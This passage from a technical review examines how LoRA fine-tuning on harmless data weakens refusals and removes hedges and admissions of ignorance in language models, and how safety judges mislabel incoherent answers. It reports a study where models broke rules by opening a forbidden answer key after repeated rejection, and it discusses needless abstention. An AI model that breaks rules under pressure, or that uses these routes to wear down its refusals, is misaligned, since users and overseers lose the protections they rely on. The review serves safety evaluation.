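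The claim that the distinction survives intact at the end of the request also depends on the test. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the probe was less accurate even in the aligned models. Where refusals weakened, its median retention was 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 at the end of the template, so the difference between the two places remains but is smaller.

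An intervention would give better evidence of cause. As in Jang and colleagues' test with capitals, researchers could copy the aligned model's state at the end of the template into the tuned model and see whether the refusal returns. If it did, but not when they copied an unrelated state, the drift would be a strong candidate for the cause.

### Does task-style data leave refusals alone?

The difference between instruction-style and task-style data would be useful to developers if they could rely on it, but another study found almost no difference. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, propose a method for protecting refusals and compare it with plain LoRA. Their plain adapters complied with about a third of harmful requests or more, whichever harmless dataset they had trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both studies used, the results were:

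| Training data | Asif and Amiri | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34–39% | 0.3% |
| MedQA | 33–38% | 1.0–1.4% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 34–59% |

The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests in Asif and Amiri's study, and different seeds and datasets in Cao and colleagues' study. The two studies' results are fairly similar for general instructions but differ more than twentyfold for mathematics and medicine.

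The choice of harmful requests explains little of this. Both studies used AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On that set alone, Asif and Amiri report 36% after training on GSM8K and 35% after training on MedQA.

The amount of training is a more likely reason. A much longer or more aggressive run could spread a change that would affect only mathematics problems after 200 steps. However, Asif and Amiri don't give the rank, learning rate or number of examples for these adapters.

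Scoring may matter as much. In Asif and Amiri's results, the refusal rate and the rate of successful attacks always add up to about 100%, so an answer that neither refuses nor helps must count as either a refusal or a successful attack. Task-style training can produce such answers, like the single-character replies that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. Cao and colleagues labeled deflections and incoherent text separately, which kept both out of their compliance figures.

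There are other signs that the two scales don't match. In one of Asif and Amiri's training runs, the same Llama model starts at 7% before any training, ten times the figure in Cao and colleagues' study. After GSM8K, 42% of the AdvBench answers had a top or near-top harmfulness rating, although only 36% counted as successful attacks. Some answers must have counted as refusals but also been rated seriously harmful, which makes the 36% hard to interpret.

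A third study is closer to Cao and colleagues' result. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning:

| Training | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| LoRA | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without LoRA | 9.2% | 9.9% |

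Task-style data again did little damage through an adapter, and more without one.

These results suggest that a short LoRA run on task-style data usually leaves refusals mostly intact. The evidence for this is much weaker for longer runs, and the OLMo result shows that even a short run can weaken them. To settle the disagreement, someone would need to train the same model on GSM8K for different lengths of time and score every answer by both methods.

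### Training for truthfulness

Some developers fine-tune a model to state fewer falsehoods, or *hallucinations*. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that this can also weaken refusals, because hallucination and refusal share parts of the model.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied *attention heads*, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They weakened or switched off one head at a time and measured how much less probable a true answer and a false answer became. If the false answer lost more probability, the head had been supporting falsehoods. They repeated the test with refusals and harmful answers, and found a notable overlap between the heads that supported falsehoods and those that supported refusals. Suppressing shared heads made the model comply with harmful requests more often, so refusals seem to depend on them.

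One proposed explanation for why the same head could support both is that safety training teaches a model to withhold some of the information it has learned. If so, a change that makes the model give more factual information could also make it give more harmful information.

They then found a direction in the model's hidden states associated with false answers and steered the model the opposite way. In one case, this raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 14.4% to 20.2%, but also raised harmful compliance on AdvBench from 0.8% to 27.9%. Weaker steering had little effect on either measure. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also increased harmful compliance.

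Pushing the hidden states hard in almost any direction might disrupt refusals, so the result would be more informative if compared with an equally strong push in a random direction. The experiment also changes the hidden states directly, which may differ from what ordinary training does.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals by dampening attention heads that support wrong answers, some of which also support refusals. Their own LoRA run gives this only limited support. After training on everyday reasoning, the model complied with harmful requests slightly more often but did not become more truthful, as its score on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA fell from 34.8% to 33.2%.

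Cao and colleagues also applied frozen probes to the outputs of individual parts of each layer, and their measurements suggest that attention heads are only part of the explanation. At the end of the template, the outputs of the MLP layers showed the largest loss, even though the adapters had changed only the attention layers. A small change in attention may therefore weaken refusals largely through its effect on later, frozen layers.

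### The mixed record of medical models

If training on harmless data tends to weaken refusals, models specialised for medicine should be less safe than their general counterparts. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 pairs of medical and general models. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

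Seven of the 14 medical models broke the principles less often than their general counterparts. The average rate was 3.4 points lower for the medical models, a difference well within what chance could produce in a sample this small. The direction depended on the model family:

| Medical models | Violations compared with the general counterpart |
|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Lower |
| Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, Aloe | Higher |
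| MedGemma, 4 billion weights | Higher |
| MedGemma, 27 billion weights | Lower |

These are finished models from different developers, some of whom may have added safety examples or started from a different version of the general model. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning the way Cao and colleagues' experiment does. Nakao and Takemoto also don't separate adapters from full fine-tuning.

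Many of the general models also refused few harmful instructions to begin with. The Llama models in the study, including the medical ones built on them, broke the principles in 81% of cases on average, and none did so in fewer than 60%. A model that already carries out most harmful instructions can't get much worse, so this test could miss a loss of refusals that would be obvious in a more cautious model.

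The medical subject matter doesn't seem to determine the outcome. Cao and colleagues trained eight models on MedQA, which is also medical, and refusals stayed nearly unchanged in all of them. To know whether its model still refuses dangerous requests, a hospital will have to test the model with its own adapter, preferably with more than one training seed.

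## How can refusals be measured when the answer format has changed?

To find out whether an adapter has weakened refusals, developers usually send the model a few hundred harmful requests and have another language model, the *judge*, label the answers. These labels can be badly wrong when training has changed the answer format. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw this with Qwen-3-4B, which answered safety questions with single characters after training on multiple-choice science. Their judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to detect unsafe content, and it labelled many of these answers unsafe.

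A safety classifier can count an answer as harmful even when it is only the letter "C", which can't help anyone commit a crime. Llama Guard labelled 27% of Qwen-3-4B's answers harmful before training and 49% at the checkpoint with the best science accuracy. For the larger Qwen-3-8B, the figure rose from 7% to 36%. Much of the change was probably a lost ability to answer in sentences, but a developer who saw only these numbers would think that training on school science had ruined the model's safety training.

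Very different answers can also get the same label. Asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, the aligned Llama-3.1-8B first refused but then gave cleaning tips, and Llama Guard labelled the answer unsafe. After LoRA training on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model answered "FALSE", which Llama Guard also labelled unsafe.

### Measuring the task and the side effects together

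Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that a safety test should start from the task and cover the checkpoints a developer would deploy, which are usually the most accurate ones.

They trained four aligned models, two from the Llama family (1 and 8 billion weights) and two from the Qwen-3 family (4 and 8 billion), on five datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, BoolQ, the multiple-choice science questions in ARC, and Science10k, whose science answers include written reasoning. The adapters had rank 16 or 64 and covered either two of the attention matrices or all linear layers. Saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes over the data) produced 400 checkpoints in total. Each checkpoint answered 1,840 safety questions from four collections.

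To detect incoherent answers, they used *perplexity*, computed with the older language model GPT-2:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. If GPT-2 gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and less predictable text has higher perplexity. The Qwen-3-4B checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score.

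Perplexity is a crude check, though. A model stuck repeating one sentence gets low perplexity because its text is very predictable, and a one-letter answer gives GPT-2 almost no text to score. Counting the answers shorter than five words would have caught the Qwen case.

### Compliance and harmfulness

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a judge supplied with SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 unsafe requests. This judge classifies answers by whether they comply with the request, while Llama Guard classifies them by whether they are harmful. After training on Alpaca, the two scores agreed more closely in the larger models. In Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose.

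*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asked for political insults to use on a mother-in-law. One tuned model replied with a bland remark about the economy and another with a list of abuse. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both as compliance, although a separate tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic scored the first reply 0.04 and the second 0.90.

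The measured change also depends on which requests are used. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on 500 requests that GPT-4o had classed as clearly malicious, so its developer could truthfully report either result.

### When judges go wrong

Judges can be unreliable on answers unlike those their developers tested them on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels and found that they often did little better than chance on such answers. However, it studied deliberate attacks rather than ordinary fine-tuning.

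The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B correctly classified 98% of 120 answers as refusals or compliance. But when a fine-tuned model answered harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, the same judge's agreement with people was only 0.48, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). The instructions let it count vague alternatives as compliance, and stricter instructions raised kappa to 0.81. A judge should therefore be checked on the tuned model's own answers, including those that are hard to classify.

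Separate labels for incoherent and compliant answers also help. Cao and colleagues told their judges to use "incoherent" for empty, garbled or off-topic text, and "compliance" for any substantive attempt to fulfil the request, even a partial one with disclaimers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) adds a label for text that is both incoherent and harmful, because a garbled answer can still contain dangerous content.

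Judges have more chances to disagree when there are more labels. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges agreed substantially more often on borderline answers when the study merged its three categories into safe and unsafe. A developer can keep the detailed labels and check whether the main result still holds after merging them, as long as nonsense answers aren't counted as unsafe.

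### Does longer training restore safety?

In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models had roughly returned to their starting rates, and Qwen-3-4B was usually below its high starting rate. Only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average than at the start. The cause of the recovery is unknown. A developer who stops after one or two epochs to save money might deploy the model when it is most harmful.

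Fraser and colleagues found no such recovery. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, and harmfulness either kept rising or stayed high through five epochs.

The choice of judge may explain part of this disagreement. Fraser and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench judge, so their "harmfulness" score measures compliance, which also rose in the Llama-3.2-1B model that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested. When Llama Guard scores fall, the model may still be accepting harmful requests but giving less dangerous answers.

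### Comparing LoRA with SafeLoRA

Format can also distort a comparison between training methods. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished adapter to preserve the original safety training. The table compares the most accurate checkpoint from each method, with harmfulness as judged by Llama Guard:

| Model and training data | Harmful before | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, SafeLoRA | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA |
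|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 5.1% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, GSM8K | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B, Science10k | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, ARC | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.8% | 86.9% | 85.9% |

SafeLoRA improved safety on GSM8K with little or no loss of accuracy, but did worse on both measures on Science10k. Its biggest apparent success is the 43-point drop in the last row. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that SafeLoRA also reduced incoherence on ARC and BoolQ, so some of that drop probably came from giving Llama Guard readable answers.

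They also report the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint in each case. Choosing a checkpoint and scoring it on the same safety questions makes it look safer than it is. This choice can also lower accuracy. On Science10k, the checkpoint chosen for Llama-3.2-1B was 9 points less accurate than plain LoRA.

### How much a score moves by chance

Fraser and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models stored in 4 bits, and repeated every training run with five random seeds. They describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but the paper's links lead to the base versions. They tested the models at two *temperatures*. At temperature 0 a model always writes its most probable next token, and higher temperatures make the choice more random.

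After four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% or 82% of the requests at temperature 0.7, depending on the seed. The runs used identical data and settings but differed by about 40 requests out of 440. Cao and colleagues' adapters also varied between seeds, by as much as 26 points.

The same model gave different scores when tested repeatedly, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. When asked to write an attack on Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one run and wrote a xenophobic attack in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased Llama's average harmfulness but had no clear effect on Mistral. The ranges for the two temperatures overlapped, so someone who had trained a single Llama model might have found that the higher temperature reduced harmfulness.

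Aligned models that have had no further fine-tuning also vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four of them at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each. Between 18% and 28% of the requests received different labels across the 20 settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between seeds for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. These changes partly cancel out in an overall score, but they matter to a developer who wants to know whether a particular request is safe.

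Larsen recommends sampling one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Compliance in Larsen's tests was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1, possibly because some answers had become too incoherent to be helpful. Incoherence may therefore have made a model look safer in these tests, whereas it made Qwen look less safe in Llama Guard's scores.

### A matched control

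A developer can measure noise with repeated runs, but to find which part of the training caused a change, they need a *matched control*, a model given the same amount of training on unobjectionable content.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used one to study the effects of bad medical advice. Kaplan trained LoRA adapters on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and others on the same questions with correct answers. With its step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B refused this share of harmful requests:

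| Training | Refused |
|---|---|
| None | 87.1% |
| Correct advice | 78.6% |
| Harmful advice | 62.3% |

Training on harmful advice seems to have lowered the refusal rate by 24.8 points compared with the untouched model, but the drop was 16.3 points compared with the matched control, which was trained on correct advice. The control's refusal rate was 8.5 points below the untouched model's, a difference within the noise.

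The control had a larger effect in other settings, where correct advice alone cut refusals by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning switched off. Kaplan calls these results exploratory. With only 35 harmful requests, the test could reliably detect drops of at least about 20 points in Llama and 23 in Qwen without reasoning, so the Llama figure is less certain.

A comparison with the untouched model still tells a company how much its product has changed. The matched control helps to explain why.

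If all the training data are harmless, the control needs different answers to the same questions. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers. Compliance rose only slightly, far less than it did after training on the original answers. Most of the damage therefore came from whatever was new to the model in the original answers, either content or format, and little came from the LoRA procedure itself. The correct medical advice was also new to Kaplan's models, which may be why even harmless training weakened their refusals.

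### The same conversation for both models

In a long conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of its prompt. If an adapter makes those answers shorter or calmer, the tuned model is soon working from a different prompt than the original model. A later refusal might then result from the earlier conversation rather than a difference in how the two models treat the request.

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by giving the aligned and fine-tuned models the same histories, token for token. They studied whether repeated rejection makes the aligned Gemma 3 27B break rules, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. The aligned model wrote the histories, in which the user either rejected its answers seven times or replied neutrally. The aligned model and several LoRA-tuned versions then each continued from these histories.

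One adapter was trained on the model's own mathematics solutions, written in a neutral tone, and on examples of finding and fixing mistakes. After seven rejections, the aligned model misbehaved in 64.7% of cases and the tuned model in 48.4%. Both models had the same conversation history, so calmer earlier answers can't explain the gap.

They also compared the models after neutral histories, where the adapter lowered misbehaviour by about 18 points, slightly more than after rejections. The adapter had made the model better behaved in general, without making it less sensitive to rejection. The other two adapters trained on narrated solutions had similar effects. All of these results come from a single model.

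To compare refusals, a tester could give each model the same conversation up to the harmful request and let it write the next answer. But if that conversation contains several full-sentence answers from the aligned model, the tuned model might imitate them and return to its old format. The tester should therefore also run conversations in which each model writes all of its own answers.

### A worked measurement plan

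Suppose a developer has trained an adapter on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers, and wants to know whether it still refuses harmful requests. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Train three adapters with different seeds. Train three control adapters on the same questions for the same number of steps, using full-sentence answers written by the aligned model.
2. Send every model about 600 harmful requests and 200 harmless open questions, with the temperature and reasoning setting that users will have. Test the aligned model twice to see how far its score moves by chance.
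3. Check coherence before using a judge. Count very short answers, compute perplexity and read a sample. If harmless questions also get single letters, the answer format has spread beyond the task.
4. Have two judges from different developers label each answer as refusal, deflection, compliance or nonsense, without telling them which model wrote it. A person should check a sample from the tuned models, including answers on which the judges disagree.
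5. Rate the compliant answers separately for harmfulness.
6. If many answers are nonsense, repeat the test with an instruction to answer in full sentences, and give that instruction to every model.

The figure of 600 is based on Kaplan's results. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many requests, so if 35 requests are enough to detect a change of about 20 points, detecting a change of 5 points takes about 16 × 35 = 560.

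Invented results, averaged over the seeds, might look like this:

| Model | Refusal | Deflection | Compliance | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Control adapters | 88% | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Science adapters | 31% | 3% | 6% | 60% |
| Science adapters, told to use full sentences | 79% | 7% | 12% | 2% |

Suppose the instruction makes no difference to the aligned model or the controls. The refusal rate drops by 59 points, but the compliance rate rises by only 2, so the change looks serious or negligible depending on which rate is reported. Among the 40% of answers that make sense, 15% comply (6 / 40), but the requests behind the coherent answers may not be typical of the rest.

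The last row is more informative. Most of the refusals return when the model writes sentences, so the letter format had hidden them. Compliance is still 7 points higher than in the controls, which suggests that training on single letters also weakened refusals. The developer should check this against the individual seeds. If the three science adapters comply with 10%, 12% and 14% of requests and the controls with 4%, 5% and 6%, the weakening is probably real. If the science adapters range from 3% to 21%, the developer needs more seeds.

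The instruction has its own drawback, because real users won't include it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety questions in the task's format instead, here multiple choice. They also cite evidence that this rewriting can itself lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, so the aligned model and the controls have to answer the rewritten questions too.

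## What happens to disclaimers, hedges and admissions of ignorance?

Suppose a user asks how long an obscure allergy drug stays in the blood. An aligned model might answer, "Probably about a day, but please check with a pharmacist," or "I couldn't find any reliable information on that." After LoRA training on short factual answers, the same model answers, "22 hours," with no disclaimer, hedge or admission of ignorance. The user can't tell whether training made the answer more reliable or only removed the expression of doubt.

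Disclaimers and hedges qualify an answer, while an admission of ignorance replaces it. Many studies count such admissions as refusals, although they are unrelated to harmful requests.

The measured rate of disclaimers can depend on what counts as a disclaimer and on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) used a language model to check 35,055 answers about mental health treatment. It found that 85.4% advised the reader to consult a professional, but only 11.2% said that the model was not a doctor or not qualified. The advice to consult a professional appeared in 95.1% of answers to people asking about themselves and 65.9% of answers to clinicians. A comparison of disclaimer rates before and after fine-tuning therefore needs the same prompts and the same definition.

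### Lost wording or changed confidence?

One possible cause is imitation. If no training answer contains a hedge or an "I don't know", the model learns to answer without them. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which uses LoRA to teach a model when to abstain, notes that training on answers alone provides no signal for when to do so. Imitation can also teach a model to admit ignorance. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the training answers to other questions it didn't know. Changing those training answers to "I don't know" can make the model say that instead.

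The other possible cause is a real change in confidence. Training may shift probability towards a single answer, which leaves the model with less uncertainty to express.

A tester can check whether tuning removed only the hedges or also changed the model's confidence by repeating a question and measuring how much the answers vary. Suppose the aligned model, when told to guess, answers the allergy question 20 times and gives its most common answer six times. If the tuned model never hedges but its 20 answers vary just as much, tuning has removed only the hedges. If 18 of the 20 answers are "22 hours", its confidence has changed, whether or not the answer is right.

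In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The model became much worse at declining questions that have no answer, but probes fitted to the original model's hidden states still separated answerable from unanswerable questions in the tuned model. Training on examples of honest behaviour for 60 steps restored much of the lost honesty. They conclude that fine-tuning damages the expression of doubt, but that the model can still recognise what it doesn't know.

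That conclusion is plausible, but two problems weaken the evidence for it. The probes used FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, so a probe could detect that a question is odd without detecting what the model knows. Some of the recovery also came from declining more questions of every kind. On FalseQA, retraining raised F1, which here measures how well refusals pick out the unanswerable questions, from 56.5% to 68.6%, but a model that declines every question would get 67% if half of them were unanswerable. The gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points.

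Their repair method, which returns selected neurons to their original weights and then makes small adjustments, gives better support. On questions about things that don't exist, it widened the gap from 13.8 to 35.8 points and hardly affected accuracy on the trained task. It also widened the gap on three other tests, but not on FalseQA.

There is also evidence that training can make a model worse at judging what it knows. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach facts to seven models. They asked each model whether it could answer a set of questions and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Accuracy rose in all seven models, but in six of them these probabilities became worse at separating questions the model got right from those it got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC for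 this separation fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to guessing.

After training, some models more often denied knowing answers they would have got right, while larger Qwen models more often claimed to know answers they got wrong. So the models' knowledge had changed without a matching change in their judgement of it, which is different from a simple rise in confidence. But training on bare facts may just have made the models worse at using the words "yes" and "no". *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't show whether training changed the information a model encodes or how the model uses that information.

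It isn't always harmful for a model to say "I don't know" less often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models abstained on 34.5% of answerable questions in one test, and attributed most of this needless abstention to instruction tuning. But training can also reduce useful abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that the Tülu models became much worse at spotting underspecified questions during supervised fine-tuning. Both results concern training by the models' developers, not adapters.

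### Teaching Llama new facts

The most detailed evidence on adapters comes from Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each one with ten different prompts. The model always answered 2,732 correctly (the known facts), sometimes answered 3,931 correctly, and never answered the other 14,373 correctly (the unknown facts).

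They then trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers for ten epochs, using between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. Some training sets added one or ten paraphrases of each unknown question, or one or ten known facts for each unknown one. Every training example paired a question with a direct answer. The adapters learned nearly all the new facts in most runs, but only 48% when the researchers mixed 3,000 of them with ten times as many known facts.

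These are the results for unknown facts alone (a dash means that the paper gives no figure):

| New facts | Refusals to answer | Different answers | MMLU | TruthfulQA, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 3,189 | 48,136 | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 758 | 48,084 | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 0 | 22,804 | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 37,394 | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 49,403 | 66.3% | 30.4% |
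| 500 | – | – | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | – | – | 57.9% | 29.4% |

The aligned model declined to answer in about 15% of cases, with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information". Training on a single fact removed three quarters of these refusals, and training on ten facts removed all of them. With a batch size of 16, training on ten facts for ten epochs takes only about ten steps.

Pletenev and colleagues describe the tuned models as more confident, but they counted refusals and didn't measure confidence. Imitation better explains how quickly the refusals disappeared. A model can't learn much about thousands of subjects from one fact about another, but it can learn to answer directly. Training on one unknown fact and ten that the model already knew also removed every refusal.

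Few of the lost refusals became consistently correct answers. After training on ten facts, the model went from never answering 111 questions correctly to answering them correctly with all ten prompts. The aligned model had declined to answer only 21% of these, or about 23. The trained model may answer other previously refused questions correctly some of the time.

The answers themselves changed too. In the runs with ten new facts, the number of different answers fell by half, and the model's most common answer, "Alençon", a town in France, appeared 9,393 times. The aligned model's most common answer, "Animalia", appeared 661 times. A model that answers "Alençon" to thousands of questions may well give the same answer each time a question is repeated, so it could seem very confident by the agreement test. In these runs, the adapter may have changed both the wording and the confidence.

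Adding known facts reduced some of the damage. With ten unknown facts alone, 2.1% of the questions moved to a better category (such as from never right to sometimes right) and 24.5% moved to a worse one. With ten known facts for each unknown one, the figures were 6.8% and 15.8%. With 3,000 unknown facts and the same mixture, more questions improved (16.3%) than got worse (14.9%). But the trained facts made up 14% of the test questions and may account for much of that improvement. MMLU accuracy in that run fell to 55.4%. With ten paraphrases per fact, it was even lower, at 44.1%.

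Both benchmarks compare the probabilities of fixed options, so a faulty answer extractor can't have caused these losses. But the training was aggressive, with a high learning rate, and less aggressive training might do less damage. In a smaller check on Mistral-7B, quality declined similarly as the number of new facts grew, but the check didn't include refusal counts.

### Counts of disclaimers

Direct counts of disclaimers before and after adapter training are hard to find, even in medicine, law and finance, where disclaimers matter most. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained QLoRA adapters for three small chat models in these fields and measured truthfulness and refusals of harmful requests, but did not count disclaimers.

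The first version of the scoring program in Paramkusham's study looked for refusals written with straight apostrophes, so it missed "I can't" written with a curly one. This made Llama 3.2 1B seem to comply with harmful requests several times more often than it did. Counting disclaimers by searching for set phrases could go wrong in the same way if training changed a model's punctuation.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of medical answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For answers about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. These figures compare successive commercial models, which differ in much more than one round of fine-tuning, so they aren't evidence about adapters. But they suggest that some aligned models already write few disclaimers for an adapter to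 remove.

In one before-and-after count, fine-tuning increased hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs of better and worse answers as rated by another language model. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98%, from 77% to 100% and from 11% to 55% on three benchmarks. The paper attributes the increase to the rating model, which favored phrases like "appears to be" and so trained the other model to use them. Fine-tuning can therefore add hedges as well as remove them, depending on what it rewards.

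A developer could measure disclaimers by asking the model the same few hundred medical questions with and without the adapter, and counting each kind of warning separately. To check whether the model dropped its disclaimers only because its answers became shorter, the developer could also train a control adapter on answers of the same length that keep their warnings.

### Training hedges in on purpose

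If fine-tuning can remove hedges by imitation, it should also be able to teach useful ones. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do this with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning:

1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. For each answer, a program finds the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. This is the model's confidence in the answer.
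3. A fixed table turns the confidence into a hedge, such as "possible" for 0.4 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.7 and "certain" above 0.9.
4. The researchers add the hedge to the answer, either at the end or woven into the sentence, and train the model on the result.

Suppose six of the ten answers name Woody Allen as a film's director. Each of those six matches five of the other nine, so its confidence is 5/9, or 0.56, and the training answer becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed the film." An answer that contradicts all the others gets the word "impossible".

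Their faithfulness score measures how closely the certainty of the wording matches this agreement. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and creative works, the scores were:

| Model and prompt | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
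| Tuned model, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Tuned model, hedge woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The 13B model did about as well on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points across the three sets.

Eikema and colleagues also compared 20 answers per question before and after training, and found that the mix of answers, ignoring hedges, had hardly changed. This is good evidence that training can alter how a model expresses doubt without changing its confidence much. They don't mention an adapter in their training details, so they probably used full fine-tuning.

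The tuned 13B model described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of the PopQA questions, which can read oddly because a person would just say "I don't know". Faithful hedges also don't make the answers true. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the method trains it to sound certain.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tried a similar idea with LoRA. They sampled ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and sorted the questions into five levels of uncertainty. Commercial models such as GPT-5 then wrote 40 sentences per question at the matching level, which gave 8,000 examples for a rank-32 adapter. A separate small model turned the hedges in Qwen's answers into numbers. The AUROC shows how well those numbers separated right answers from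 wrong ones:

| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.663 | 0.565 |
| With adapter, ordinary prompt | 0.577 | 0.733 |

On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the adapter made the model's previously useless hedges informative. On new questions from SimpleQA, the gain was small, and asking the original model to hedge worked better. However, the commercial models had the correct answers when they wrote the training sentences, so the adapter learned to add doubt to true statements that Qwen often didn't know, whereas Eikema and colleagues added it to the model's own answers.

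The training set also needs questions on which the model is unsure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used LoRA to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched the agreement among its answers. The planned experiment failed because it kept only questions for which the model's most common answer was right, which left too little variety in the confidence levels. The researchers then restored the other 893 of the 2,000 questions, which they hadn't planned to do.

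### Do hedging words track confidence?

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 released models on 11 datasets, prompting them to hedge when uncertain. They again measured a model's confidence by agreement among repeated answers, then averaged it for each hedge, such as "I think", over the sentences containing that hedge. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still do well, as long as it used the word consistently.

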